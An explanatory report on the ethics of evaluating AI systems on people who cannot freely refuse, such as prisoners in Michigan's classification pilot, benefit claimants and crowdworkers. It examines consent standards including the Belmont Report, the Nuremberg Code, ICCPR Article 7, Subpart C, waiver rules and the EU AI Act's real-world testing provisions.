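# The Ethics of Evaluating AI Systems on People Who Cannot Refuse

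## What it means to test AI on people who cannot refuse

Organisations that build or buy AI systems often test them on people who did not agree to take part or had no practical way to decline. For example, on 1 December 2026 the Michigan Department of Corrections began piloting a tool in selected men's prisons that predicts which prisoners are likely to be violent and helps to set their security levels. A prisoner's level determines how freely he moves, how closely staff supervise him and what he can do each day. The department's announcement, reprinted in WHMI's *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, describes the pilot as a test of how well the tool performs before any wider use, and does not mention asking prisoners for their agreement.

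Michigan does not call the tool AI. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that its developer, the nonprofit Recidiviz, describes its wider corrections platform as using AI, while the state refers only to "evidence-based and historical data". When it announced the pilot, the state also did not say what information the predictions use, whether staff can override them or how it will check for bias. Whether the tool is called AI matters less than it might seem, because a simple statistical formula that sorts prisoners raises the same question of consent as a complex one.

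### Kinds of test

Evaluation means measuring what an AI system does, how well it works and what harm it causes. The Michigan pilot is an evaluation, but accounts differ on what it will measure. The department expects the tool to predict future violence about 30% more accurately. Daily Press' *State launches new prisoner classification system, goal to reduce inmate violence* (2026) gives the goal as cutting the risk of violence by 30%. These are different measures, because a prison could predict violence more accurately without reducing it.

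The kind of test the department needs depends on which of the two claims it wants to check. In a shadow test, the system runs on real cases, but the people who make decisions never see its output. The tool would score every prisoner, staff would keep assigning levels by the old method, and analysts would later check whether the high scorers were the ones who got into fights. That would be decent evidence about prediction, but it could not show that the tool reduces violence, because nobody's placement would have changed. To show that, the department needs a live test, in which the output can affect what happens to the people tested. The pilot appears to be live. Shawn Brewer, the department's assistant deputy director, told Daily Press that officials are comparing data to judge the risks of each placement, with the aim of sending prisoners to prisons that suit them.

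Companies more often run A/B tests, in which they show randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. A bank might give half its customers one chatbot and half another, then count the complaints. In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the fault, and the person at risk is often the tester. Much of this work goes to crowdworkers, who are paid by the task, usually through an online platform, to label, rate or provoke AI output. In this report, a test subject is anyone whose behaviour, data or treatment is used to evaluate an AI system, whether or not that person knows it.

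### Training, testing and use

People often confuse training an AI system on a person's data, testing it on that person, and using it on them. Training adjusts the system until its outputs fit records about that person and many others. Testing measures how the system performs on their case. Using it means letting its output influence a decision about them.

An AI tool can be trained on a person's data, tested on him, or used to make decisions about him, and each can happen without the others. A man who left prison in 2015 may have his file in a training set and never encounter the resulting tool. Any complaint he has is about privacy and how the use of his record will affect others. A prisoner in a shadow test gets a score that changes nothing for him. A prisoner sent to a stricter wing because of a long-established tool is fully affected by it, although nobody is trying to learn anything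 from his case. Agreeing to one of these uses also does not mean agreeing to the others. A patient who lets a hospital train a diagnostic program on her scans has not agreed to let an unproven version of that program diagnose her.

A pilot can train, use and test a tool at the same time, and Michigan's probably does. The department's director, Heidi Washington, said that historical data had created the tool. If she meant the records of earlier prisoners, those records were used for training. Since 1 December the department has also been using the tool on prisoners and testing it by watching how well it does. New data will keep coming in, because the redesigned system takes in information in real time, while the old one relied on scheduled reviews. The results may also be used to change the scoring. In *Dynamic Classification*, the developer, Recidiviz, offers to check whether an agency's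 scores predict violence and to suggest changes that would make them more accurate. If Michigan accepts, a single assault could raise a prisoner's security level, count for or against the tool's accuracy and help to tune the next version.

### Four ways refusal fails

Custody is the clearest case. A man in one of the pilot prisons cannot leave, and his security level applies to him whether or not he cooperates. Recidiviz offers an opt-out from its AI to partner agencies, so only the department can refuse. Custody also gives authorities access to a great deal of personal data. For example, Manríquez (2026) reports in *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked vendors about building voiceprints from detainees' recorded phone calls.

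Other people are free to leave but depend on what they would lose. If a welfare office tries out a scoring program on every application, a claimant can avoid the trial only by withdrawing the claim, and then has no money for rent. A job applicant who objects to an experimental AI interview can look for another employer, but this is easier for someone with savings. The term "captive population" covers both prisoners and people who depend on an authority for something they need and would suffer serious hardship if they left or declined.

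Other people could refuse if they knew they were being tested. A user in an A/B test sees only the product, and the members of a Reddit forum had no reason to suspect that researchers were posting AI-written comments to test whether the comments changed anyone's mind. Such users could close their accounts at any time, but they have no cause to because they don't know about the test.

Needing the pay also makes it hard to refuse, though less visibly. A crowdworker who rates chatbot answers for a living may open a batch of tasks and find page after page of graphic abuse. They can skip the batch, but they would lose the day's earnings and might worry about how skipping affects their standing on the platform.

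These failures often occur together. A detained asylum seeker whose interview recording is used to test speech software also depends on the interviewer's agency for protection and may never hear about the test.

### What counts as consent

The standard account of consent comes from medical and behavioural research. In 1974 the US Congress set up a national commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people, and in 1979 the commission published the Belmont Report (full text in *Read the Belmont Report*, US Department of Health and Human Services). In the report, informed consent has three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness.

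Information covers the purpose of the research, the procedure, the risks and expected benefits, and the right to ask questions and to withdraw. Federal rules now require the information a reasonable person would want before deciding, according to an AmeriCorps notice in the Federal Register (2024), and University of Nevada, Reno's *Revised Common Rule requirements for informed consent* adds that the key facts must come first, in concise form. Hidden tests do not meet these requirements. The commissioners did allow researchers to withhold some information if the study truly needs it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan for telling subjects afterwards where appropriate. They also warned against confusing disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator. A company has the kind of reason the commissioners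 accepted if it keeps an A/B test quiet because users would behave differently if they knew, but not if it does so because it fears complaints.

Comprehension depends on the subject's language, maturity and state of mind, and on having time to think. An asylum seeker who barely reads the language of a consent screen receives the information without comprehending it.

Custody, dependence and need undermine consent by making it less voluntary. The commissioners distinguished coercion, an overt threat of harm to obtain compliance, from undue influence, the offer of an excessive or improper reward. A consent form must therefore state that refusal brings no penalty and no loss of benefits "to which the subject is otherwise entitled", as Columbia University's *General requirements for informed consent (45 CFR 46.116)* puts it. This wording protects a welfare claimant with a legal right to payment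 better than a job applicant, who is not entitled to the job. The concept of undue influence also fits crowdworkers poorly, because it mostly concerns offers too generous to resist, whereas crowdworkers are offered a small sum that they cannot do without. The commissioners came closer to this case when they added that an ordinary inducement may become undue if the subject is especially vulnerable.

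The Nuremberg Code of 1947, an older and stricter standard, followed the trials of physicians who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. It required that a subject be "so situated as to be able to exercise free power of choice". The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) recounts that many readers took those words to rule out all research on prisoners.

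### Ethics boards and minimal risk

An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, reviews research on people before it starts. It can approve a proposal, ask for changes or reject it. Under certain conditions, it can also grant a waiver of consent, which allows researchers to study people without their informed consent. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) drew on workshops with 42 members of research institutions and found that boards concentrate on whether researchers will protect participants' privacy, anonymise their data and obtain their consent. The boards' scope usually excludes the finished technology's possible effects on society. Much AI research never reaches a board because it uses public or repurposed datasets that many guidelines exempt.

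Whether a test goes to a review board often depends on whether it counts as research. The main American regulation, the Common Rule, covers research that most federal agencies conduct or fund. eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* defines research as a systematic investigation, "including research development, testing, and evaluation", that aims to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Testing an AI system can clearly qualify. But the regulation excludes the collection and analysis of records by or for a criminal justice agency, where the law authorises the activity and its purpose is solely criminal justice. Michigan could say that its pilot is only prison management, but Brewer said that many other jurisdictions are waiting to see how the system does, which sounds more like generalisable knowledge. Where the Common Rule does apply, a study involving prisoners loses the usual exemptions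 from review, unless it includes them only incidentally. If the pilot is not research, the Common Rule does not require a review.

The Belmont Report applies a broader test, requiring review of any activity that includes an element of research. In a footnote, however, it declines to set policy for "social experimentation" because its problems might differ from those of medicine, and leaves the matter to a later body. A trial of a prison or welfare tool looks much more like social experimentation than like a drug trial.

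How strictly a board treats a study depends largely on whether the risk is minimal. Under the Common Rule, risk is minimal when the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* raises the question of whose daily life counts. Seriously ill patients may routinely have biopsies and lumbar punctures, and if their routine set the baseline, they would get less protection than healthy people. The same reasoning applies to a crowdworker who already reads violent text all day, because one more day of it would be ordinary for that worker but could still do harm.

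Besides physical harm, the commissioners counted legal, social and economic harm, and a wrong classification can cause all three. Hakim Crampton of the advocacy group Citizens for Prison Reform told Daily Press about a young man who stayed in prison past his earned release date because his file still listed him as a gang member. Only after a reassessment found that he had not been involved with the gang for years could he join a programme and go home. The new tool was not involved, but the case shows how much a label can harm someone.

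### The three Belmont principles

Consent and risk assessment rest on more general principles, which the Belmont Report names as respect for persons, beneficence and justice.

Respect for persons requires treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those whose ability to decide is limited. For an AI test, this normally means telling people about it and letting them refuse. The commissioners openly acknowledged that the two requirements conflict for prisoners. Barring prisoners from research denies them a choice that others have, but inviting them exposes them to pressures that may lead them to agree to things they would otherwise refuse.

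Beneficence is the duty to avoid harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. Anyone running an AI test would have to reduce the risks to those the test needs, and ask whether it needs human subjects at all or could begin with old records or a shadow test. The principle also gives some support to testing, because "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", as the commissioners wrote, and learning it may put somebody at risk. Their one absolute limit is that brutal or inhumane treatment is never justified.

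Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commissioners had in mind the Tuskegee study, in which researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor rural Black men long after an effective treatment was available. They wanted reviewers to check whether investigators choose prisoners, welfare patients or minorities for reasons related to the problem under study, or because they are easy to reach and manipulate. When research carries risk and offers no therapy, investigators should recruit less burdened groups first, unless the study directly concerns the conditions of a more burdened group. This exception covers testing a prison classification tool on prisoners, since only prisoners have security levels, but not testing a chatbot for the general public on benefit claimants first because an agency already has their phone numbers.

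### Five positions

People who accept most of this vocabulary still disagree about when testing without consent is permissible. The strictest view is that nobody may test an AI system on a person who has not freely agreed, however valuable the results. A more permissive view is that an independent board may waive consent when the risk is low and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Some defenders of industry practice regard tests on users as a normal part of improving a product that needs no more permission than any other change. Advocates of a safety exception argue that the need to find dangers in AI systems can justify testing without consent. Some critics hold that certain systems should never be tested on captive people, even with a board's approval and the subjects' signed consent.

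## The view that no one may be tested without free consent

According to the strictest of the five positions, testing an AI system on someone who has not freely agreed wrongs that person even if nothing bad comes of it. Suppose a detention centre runs an experimental lie detector over recordings of asylum interviews, hides the scores from the officials who decide claims, and deletes them a month later. No claim turns out differently, and no applicant ever hears about the test. On this view, the centre has still wronged the applicants because it made them serve a purpose they had no chance to refuse.

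This view goes back to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Passengers use a bus driver as a means of getting home, but they don't treat him merely as a means or wrong him, because he agreed to do the job. The asylum applicants did not agree to be used in a test.

Good results therefore cannot make up for missing consent. If the lie detector later spares thousands of people a false accusation, they benefit, but the first group still had no choice. The Declaration of Helsinki, which the World Medical Association adopted in 1964, has a related principle. It warned that the interests of science and society should never take precedence over the subject's wellbeing, as Constantin (2018) recounts in *Human Subject Research*. Pont (2008), in *Ethics in research involving prisoners*, blames past abuses partly on the opposite belief, that society's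 needs outweigh the individual's, and partly on researchers who saw prisoners as cheap and stable subjects.

The hardest part of applying this view is deciding where record-keeping ends and testing on a person begins. Prisons routinely count assaults and compare one wing with another, and hardly anyone thinks a prisoner must agree before a guard records his fight. One reasonable place to draw the line is where an unproven system produces a judgement about an individual, as the lie detector does. Most shadow tests would then require free consent, which some defenders of the view may find too strict.

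### The legal texts

The first article of *The Nuremberg Code* calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be free of force, fraud, deceit and duress, and must know the nature, duration and purpose of the experiment before agreeing. No hidden test could meet those terms, and the article makes no exception for low risk or valuable findings. However, the code is not a treaty. Khan and Hoffman (2025), in *When Should Surgical Human Subject Research Involve Patients Who Are Incarcerated?*, note that no international agency ever formally adopted it, although later standards built on it.

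The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, binds the states that have joined it. The first sentence of Article 7 bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The second, which begins "In particular", forbids medical or scientific experimentation on anyone "without his free consent".

In *CCPR General Comment No. 20* (1992), the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained how it interprets Article 7. States must protect people from private offenders as well as officials, and mental suffering counts as well as physical pain. The article also allows no limitation, even in a public emergency. If an AI test falls under Article 7, the danger of AI could not justify running it without consent.

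The committee listed detainees among people who cannot give valid consent, and said that nobody should subject them to experiments that may be "detrimental to their health". This is stricter than the free-consent position in one respect, because a detainee's signature would not make such an experiment acceptable. The committee was less clear about harmless experiments, but if detainees cannot give valid consent, the treaty's wording would seem to rule those out too. According to Constantin, the Geneva Conventions similarly prohibit medical or scientific experiments on prisoners of war unless the prisoner's own needs justify them.

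### Whether an AI test is "scientific experimentation"

The treaty does not define the phrase, so its meaning depends heavily on what the drafters intended. The UN General Assembly's *Draft International Covenants on Human Rights* (1958), the report of the committee that settled the wording, records that the draft covered only experiments "involving risk" until delegates removed those words by 41 votes to 8. They also rejected, by 40 to 15, an Australian proposal to ban only experiments that amounted to torture or to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Opponents had objected that the Australian text would permit other experiments without the subject's consent or even knowledge. Most A/B tests are experiments of this kind.

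These votes favour a broad reading. If risk is not part of the definition, a company cannot escape Article 7 by showing that its test was safe. According to the UN General Assembly's minutes for 15 October 1958, Panama's delegate argued for leaving risk out because the subject can rarely tell whether he is at risk, which makes the researcher the only judge. The delegate also thought that an experiment with a legitimate purpose could become criminal if the researchers treated their subjects as guinea pigs.

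The case for a narrow reading rests on the words "In particular", which the delegates kept and which tie the article's second sentence to its first. The Netherlands delegate, whose amendment produced the final text, said this link made it clear that the article meant experiments amounting to torture or to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Romania's delegate thought most of the committee did not mean to cover normal experiments at all. A prison department could add that it is running prisons, not doing science. Lawyers also have good reason to read the article narrowly because it allows no exceptions. If every comparison counted as an experiment, a shop that showed its customers two colours of button would be breaking the same article that bans torture.

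But the Netherlands delegate's remarks the following day weaken the narrow reading. According to the UN General Assembly's minutes, he argued that some treatment becomes cruel, inhuman or degrading only because the person did not consent to it, and he called this the crux of the matter. If he was right, an experiment can violate the article without injuring anyone.

The drafting record does not settle the question, but it makes some AI tests much more likely than others to count as prohibited treatment. The Human Rights Committee says that whether treatment is prohibited depends on its nature, purpose and severity, and that prolonged solitary confinement may qualify. The case would therefore be strong against a trial in which an unproven algorithm sends some prisoners into isolation so that officials can compare them with the rest. It would be weak against a shadow test on old files, and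 there would be hardly any case against the coloured buttons.

### Stateville, Holmesburg and Guatemala

Twentieth-century American prison research is harder to judge than the Nazi experiments because it often involved some form of consent. From 1944, University of Chicago researchers infected several hundred prisoners at Stateville Penitentiary in Illinois with malaria to test drugs for the armed forces. The men volunteered and signed forms, and some won earlier release. Many Americans admired such work. *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), a report by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, recounts that several state commissions endorsed wartime prison research. The American Medical Association opposed giving people convicted of particularly serious crimes the privilege of taking part. At Nuremberg, defence lawyers cited Stateville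 to argue that the Americans had done much the same as their clients.

From 1951 to 1974, the dermatologist Albert Kligman tested products and chemicals on prisoners at Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia for companies and the US Army. The experiments had no wartime justification. The men let researchers put lotions, and in some cases the highly toxic compound dioxin, on their skin for small fees because they had few other ways to earn money there. The Institute of Medicine quotes Allen Hornblum, who wrote about the experiments in *Acres of Skin* (1998), as saying that it is far easier for bad intentions to take hold "behind those prison walls and razor wire".

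Between 1946 and 1953, American and Guatemalan investigators deliberately exposed prisoners, soldiers and psychiatric patients in Guatemala to syphilis and other diseases without asking for their consent. Constantin puts the number of subjects at about 1,500 and adds that the investigators never published their findings.

The Guatemala experiments are an easy case for anyone who thinks consent matters, but the Stateville experiments are harder because the prisoners signed and the cause was good. Anyone who requires free consent, and not merely a signature, has to ask what other ways the prisoners had to shorten their sentences.

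### Why the 1976 commission chose protection

The US National Commission, which later wrote the Belmont Report, took up that question when drug companies still routinely tested drugs on prisoners. In a 1975 industry survey, 14 companies reported testing 71 substances on nearly 3,600 prisoners in the earliest phase of human trials. The president of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association testified that there were few alternatives, and *Prisoners as Research Subjects* describes the moral argument that followed, that the good of society required using prisoners. The survey gave this claim little support, since 35 of the 51 companies that replied used no prisoners, and companies also reported recruiting students, soldiers and their own employees.

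The National Commission had to choose between letting prisoners decide for themselves and protecting them from pressure, a dilemma the Belmont Report later described. It considered two views, both based on respect for persons and justice. One was that prisoners should be free to volunteer, since barring them would deny one class of people benefits that others can have. The other was that some people regularly do things they would avoid if they were stronger or better off, and that respecting them means protecting them from whatever pushes them to do those things.

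The commissioners chose protection, even though prisoners had told them they did not need it. At the State Prison of Southern Michigan in Jackson, two drug companies had put up their own research buildings, and about 800 of the 5,200 prisoners were in the subject pool. Participants valued the research and felt free to leave it. The commissioners accepted that nearly all prisoner-subjects thought of themselves as volunteers, but concluded that poverty and deprivation in prison compromised the men's freedom. Later studies, discussed in a later section, have asked prisoners more carefully whether they feel coerced.

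Their argument from justice, like the Belmont Report's, was that prisoners were easy to reach. Researchers could bring them studies that better-placed people would refuse, prison authorities could manipulate the arrangements, and the social classes that fill prisons seldom got the full benefit of the resulting medical advances. The argument did not depend on danger, and they thought the risks of research might be rather small compared with those of other occupations.

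Prisoners who took part in research tended to be white and better educated, even in prisons where most inmates were not white. This did not fit the view that research exploited prisoners, but the commissioners called the evidence inconclusive. They pointed out that if participants were right to see research as a benefit, white prisoners were getting more than their share of it.

The commissioners did not recommend a ban. Research with no benefit for its subjects could go ahead if the reasons for using prisoners were compelling and the prison met a long list of conditions. Prisoners had to be able to write to outsiders without censorship, and a grievance committee had to include representatives they had elected. The prison also had to meet 17 standards for living conditions, including no overcrowding, working toilets and single cells for those who wanted them. The researchers had to prove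 that the prison met all these conditions. The commissioners wrote that if conditions improved enough, prisoners should not lose the opportunity to take part.

Two of their remarks apply closely to prison software. They observed that new prison practices often resemble behavioural research but officials seldom introduce them as research. They also told review boards to be particularly cautious about studies of practices meant mainly to make prisoners conform to behavioural norms, because conforming may not benefit the prisoner.

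### Subpart C

In 1978 the federal government issued special rules for research on prisoners, known as Subpart C of 45 CFR 46, the same part of the federal code that contains the Common Rule. eCFR's *Permitted research involving prisoners* still carried them in June 2026. They apply only to research that the Department of Health and Human Services conducts or supports, and HHS lists four permitted categories:

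- studies of the causes and effects of incarceration and of criminal behaviour, if they involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience;
- studies of prisons as institutions, or of prisoners as incarcerated persons, under the same limits;
- research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, such as hepatitis, addiction or sexual assault, after the department has consulted experts and published a notice;
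- research on practices that are meant to improve the subject's own health or well-being and have a reasonable probability of doing so.

A waiver issued in 2003 added a narrow fifth category for epidemiology. The rules do not include the commission's conditional route for other research, so a drug trial that neither concerns prisoners nor helps them fits no category, however good the conditions in the prison are.

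The review board must include at least one prisoner, or a prisoner representative with suitable background and experience. Most of the other members must have no connection with the prison apart from their seat on the board. The board must also find that non-prisoners would accept similar risks and that parole boards will ignore participation. Researchers must tell each prisoner in advance that taking part will not affect parole, which would be difficult to do in a secret test.

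To limit inducements, the board compares what a participant gains with the food, medical care, amenities and earnings available to other prisoners, and must reject the study if the difference is large enough to impair his judgement of the risks. Even a tablet computer could be a large gift to somebody who spends most of the day in a cell. The commissioners had also recognised that pay can be too low, since a low prison wage lets sponsors take advantage of captive labour. They mentioned a proposal that sponsors pay the outside rate, with the subject receiving the prison rate and the difference going into a fund for all inmates.

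### Which AI tests in a prison would fit

Subpart C would cover Michigan's classification pilot only if the pilot counted as research and HHS conducted or supported it. But Subpart C's categories are still a useful check on any prison test, whoever pays for it.

A shadow test of a violence-prediction tool would probably fit. It is a study of criminal behaviour or of prisoners as incarcerated persons, and the risk is minimal as long as the scores never reach staff. The researchers would have to guard against leaks, because an officer who learned of a man's high score might treat him differently.

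A live test of the same tool is much harder to fit into a permitted category. Moving a prisoner to a higher security level is more than an inconvenience. Developers could say that the tool improves prisoners' well-being by preventing assaults. That may be true of the men who avoid being attacked, but the rule concerns the subject's own well-being, and a man moved to a stricter wing because of the tool is also a subject. A tool used only to find prisoners whose security level was too high would fit this category better. For a tool like Michigan's, the most likely category is research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners, which includes sexual assault and could also cover violence. The department would then have to consult experts and publish a notice. The parole rule might still be an obstacle, because a parole board that sees a man's security level sees a result of the test.

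A chatbot that offers treatment for addiction or depression could qualify as a practice meant to help the subject, if there was already some reason to expect it to work. If the researchers included a comparison group that might not benefit, they would again need the expert consultation and public notice.

Testing a general product on prisoners fits none of the categories of research that Subpart C permits. A company that asked inmates to try out a consumer chatbot, or used their phone calls to measure how well its speech software identifies voices, would be using them because they were available. Immigration detainees might not get this protection. Subpart C covers people held in a "penal institution", including under civil law, so a detainee in a county jail has a stronger claim to it than one in a dedicated immigration centre.

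Subpart C puts the strict view only partly into law. It adds to the ordinary research rules, which still allow boards to waive consent under conditions that the next section explains.

### Whether protection goes too far

Critics object that rules meant to stop exploitation have shut prisoners out of research that could help them. The Institute of Medicine reports that in 1997 New York's prisons held an estimated 9,456 people with HIV, of whom eight were in clinical trials. Khan and Hoffman argue that the extra approvals needed for research on prisoners discourage researchers from enrolling them and leave doctors with little data on prisoners' health. They cite a study of Florida's largest county in which acute surgical disease or injury caused nearly a quarter of inmate deaths, although only a third of those who died had received surgery.

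The objection also concerns choice. Lawrence Gostin, who chaired the Institute of Medicine's committee, says in Scientific American's *Should Prisoners Be Used in Medical Experiments?* that prisoners should not lose "all say" in how their lives unfold. The bioethicist Heather Draper and her colleagues add that taking part in research contributes to society, and that exclusion cuts prisoners off from the moral community. They suggest that prisoners may value taking part as a way "to redeem, atone and reconcile". BioEdge's *Do prisoners have a right to participate in clinical trials?* traces that phrase to a 1996 article whose author meant it ironically.

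It is less certain that the rules are to blame. Draper surveyed 293 members of British research ethics committees and 69 researchers, and the strongest reasons they gave for leaving prisoners out were practical difficulties, ahead of coercion or restrictive guidance. In the United States the approvals are one of those difficulties, so changing the rules might help more there.

Someone who holds the strict view can accept most of this. Gostin and Draper want prisoners to be able to consent, and the strict view forbids only tests on people who have not consented. The Institute of Medicine's committee proposed replacing the fixed categories with a case-by-case weighing of risks and benefits, but it still required consent. The medical examples also depend on prisoners getting something from the trial. A patient with HIV may join one to obtain a drug he could not otherwise get, but a prisoner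 moved to a stricter wing by an algorithm being tested gets nothing he would have asked for. Daniel Murphy, a former federal prisoner who became a professor, asked the committee why researchers were drawn to 2 million prisoners in a country of 275 million, if not because prisoners are a controlled population.

The objection is stronger for tools that prisons will use anyway. Under a rule that forbids testing without consent but does not cover use, a prison could impose an unproven classification tool on everyone as long as it never studied the results. Prisoners would bear the same risk, and nobody would find out whether the tool worked. Defenders of the strict view can answer that imposing an unproven tool is also wrong, and that officials should first have to show evidence from willing subjects. Subpart C does not require this, because it regulates only research and does not restrict what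 software prisons buy.

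## The view that independent reviewers may waive consent

People who would let an independent reviewer waive consent for some low-risk studies agree that researchers should normally ask. One of their arguments for exceptions is that asking can leave out the people a study most needs to include. Suppose a benefits agency wants to know whether a fraud-detection model wrongly flags people who write poor English. Those people are the least likely to understand and return a consent letter, and claimants who have had trouble with the agency before have reason to refuse. The researchers would end up testing the model mostly on confident people with orderly files, and would learn little about the people it is most likely to harm.

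Supporters of this view also argue that consent protects captive people poorly. A prisoner who depends on the staff may sign whatever they hand him. A reviewer from outside the prison can reject a bad test without fearing retaliation from the staff, so her power to refuse may protect the prisoner better than his own consent does.

Those who hold the strict view will object that the reviewer is consenting for people who never chose her. Defenders of waivers can admit this and still think the wrong is slight if the test does nothing that those people would have reason to mind. Their case therefore depends on how demanding the conditions for a waiver are and on who checks that they are met.

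### The waiver criteria

Under the Common Rule (45 CFR 46.116(f)), an ethics board must find and document that a study meets five criteria before it waives consent. Medical College of Wisconsin's *Waiver of Informed Consent Procedure* has the four original ones, and the current version, in a guide from Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College, adds one about identifiable data:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
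- researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if it uses identifiable private information or biological samples, researchers could not practicably do it with unidentifiable ones;
- the waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- whenever appropriate, researchers will give the subjects further relevant information afterwards.

Until recently, these criteria did not apply to trials of drugs and medical devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including trials of diagnostic AI. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) introduced a similar waiver for clinical investigations that pose no more than minimal risk.

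The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) publishes international ethical guidelines for health research. Under Guideline 10 of the 2016 edition, a committee may waive consent if the research would not be feasible or practicable without the waiver, poses no more than minimal risk and has important social value. The Common Rule's waiver criteria do not include social value, so a company testing which chatbot sells more insurance might meet them but fail the CIOMS criteria. Guideline 10 also requires researchers and committees to look first for a reduced form of consent that would still let people understand the general nature of the study and decide whether to join. For example, a benefits agency could tell claimants that it is trying out software on their applications without telling them what the software looks for.

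### The criteria applied to a fraud model

Suppose a university team with a federal grant runs the fraud model on every application a state benefits agency receives over six months. Caseworkers never see the scores. The team later compares the model's flags with the findings of the agency's ordinary investigations and checks whether the model made more mistakes about people with poor English.

The board would start with risk. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which advises the US health secretary, interpreted each of the original criteria in a letter (SACHRP, 2008). It said that minimal risk should be judged against the daily life of the average person in the general population, not that of the proposed subjects. The board therefore could not use claimants' familiarity with suspicion to argue that the risk is minimal. It would also have to consider how badly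 a mishap could hurt claimants, since a leaked fraud flag might leave one unable to pay rent. If the team stores the scores where caseworkers cannot access them, the risk is probably minimal.

On practicability, the committee wanted boards to ask whether the research itself would be impracticable if consent were required, which is a harder test to meet than whether consent would be difficult to obtain. Convenience, cost and speed are not enough by themselves, so the expense of posting 40,000 consent letters would not meet the test. The team's better argument is bias, because the committee accepted that a study may be impracticable if including only the people who agree would skew its conclusions.

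The team probably doesn't need applicants' names. It has to give the model the text of each application and link that text to the result of any investigation, but the agency could replace names with codes before handing over the files. Some applicants would still be identifiable from what they wrote about their illnesses or families, so the team would have to explain why it needs those passages.

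SACHRP told boards to judge the effect on rights and welfare by checking whether another law already gives people a right to consent, and whether the subjects would generally object if they knew about the waiver and its purpose. One of its examples was research on placentas. Placentas have special significance in some cultures, so using them without asking could wrong people even if it did them no physical or financial harm. Benefit claimants might accept a study that checks for bias but resent one that prepares for harsher fraud enforcement, even if the two studies followed identical procedures. The board would have to talk to some claimants to find out.

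This criterion can conflict with the one on practicability. If half the claimants would refuse, a study limited to volunteers would be badly biased, which is a reason to grant the waiver, but the refusals would also show that many claimants object, which is a reason to deny it. A waiver is easier to defend when people would not reply because they are busy or confused than when they would refuse.

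The last criterion leaves the board some discretion. SACHRP thought researchers seldom need to contact people whose old records they have reviewed. This team would be scoring current applications, so sending claimants a letter at the end of the study seems appropriate, and it would give them their first chance to complain.

A board could reasonably approve the shadow test on these terms, but not a live version under the same waiver, because a mistaken flag might stop somebody's payments, which is more than minimal risk.

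### The waiver for benefit programmes

The agency may have another way to run a live test. The Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for informed consent* (2019) contains a separate waiver, 45 CFR 46.116(e), for research on public benefit and service programmes. It applies when state or local officials conduct the research or must approve it. According to Saint Mary-of-the-Woods College's guide, it covers studies of the procedures for obtaining benefits and of possible changes to them. The research must be impracticable without the waiver, but the provision does not require the risk to be minimal.

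A live trial of the fraud model could therefore qualify even if it delayed some people's money. The board would still have to find the risks reasonable under its ordinary approval rules, but would no longer have to find them low. Defenders usually argue that governments change benefit rules all the time without asking claimants, and that researchers can at least learn from a controlled trial what a change does. This is a fair argument for running trials, but a weaker one for relaxing the risk criterion for people who depend on the programme while keeping it for college students who fill in questionnaires.

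### Emergency research

American rules also allow some dangerous research without consent. *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (21 CFR 50.24) dates from 1996 and covers trials on people with life-threatening conditions, such as cardiac arrest, for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Patients must be too ill to consent, treatment must start before researchers can get consent from a legal representative, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. The trial must also offer patients a prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies.

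Several safeguards take the place of consent. A physician with no part in the trial must agree with the board's decision. Researchers must try to reach a representative or relative while there is still time to treat the patient, and give a relative the chance to object. They must tell the patient about the trial as soon as they feasibly can and let him leave it. An independent committee monitors the data. If a board refuses a trial on ethical grounds, the sponsor must inform the FDA and any other board that reviews an equivalent study, which makes it harder for the sponsor to find a more lenient board.

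Before the trial begins, researchers must consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which the patients will come, and publish their plans, including the risks and expected benefits. They must publish the results afterwards. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes this as the community in essence giving its "consent". This overstates the community's role, because the regulation requires researchers to consult the community but does not let it veto the trial.

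An AI system that guides the treatment of unconscious stroke patients might qualify for this exception. Tests on prisoners and benefit claimants would not, because those people are awake and the authority knows who they are and could ask them. UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings* notes that the health department's version of the exception also excludes prisoners, although the FDA's does not. Some advocates of a safety exception treat AI danger as a similar emergency, an analogy that a later section examines. Even if that analogy fails, community consultation would suit many ordinary AI tests. A benefits agency could put its testing plan to claimants' groups and publish the results whether or not it also needs a waiver.

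### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union has rules specifically for testing AI on people. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, mostly does not cover research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. That exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, meaning temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulation (Article 2(8), in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024). The rules for these tests concern high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, education, policing and asylum.

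Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, the developer must write a test plan that sets out the aims, methods, places, people and duration, and submit it to the national market surveillance authority, the body that enforces product rules. Where national law recognises approval by silence, the test counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. An American ethics board, by contrast, must document why a study meets each waiver criterion. The European test needs review by an ethics board only if another European or national law requires it.

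A test may last up to six months. The developer can extend it for another six months without waiting for new approval if it notifies the authority and explains why.

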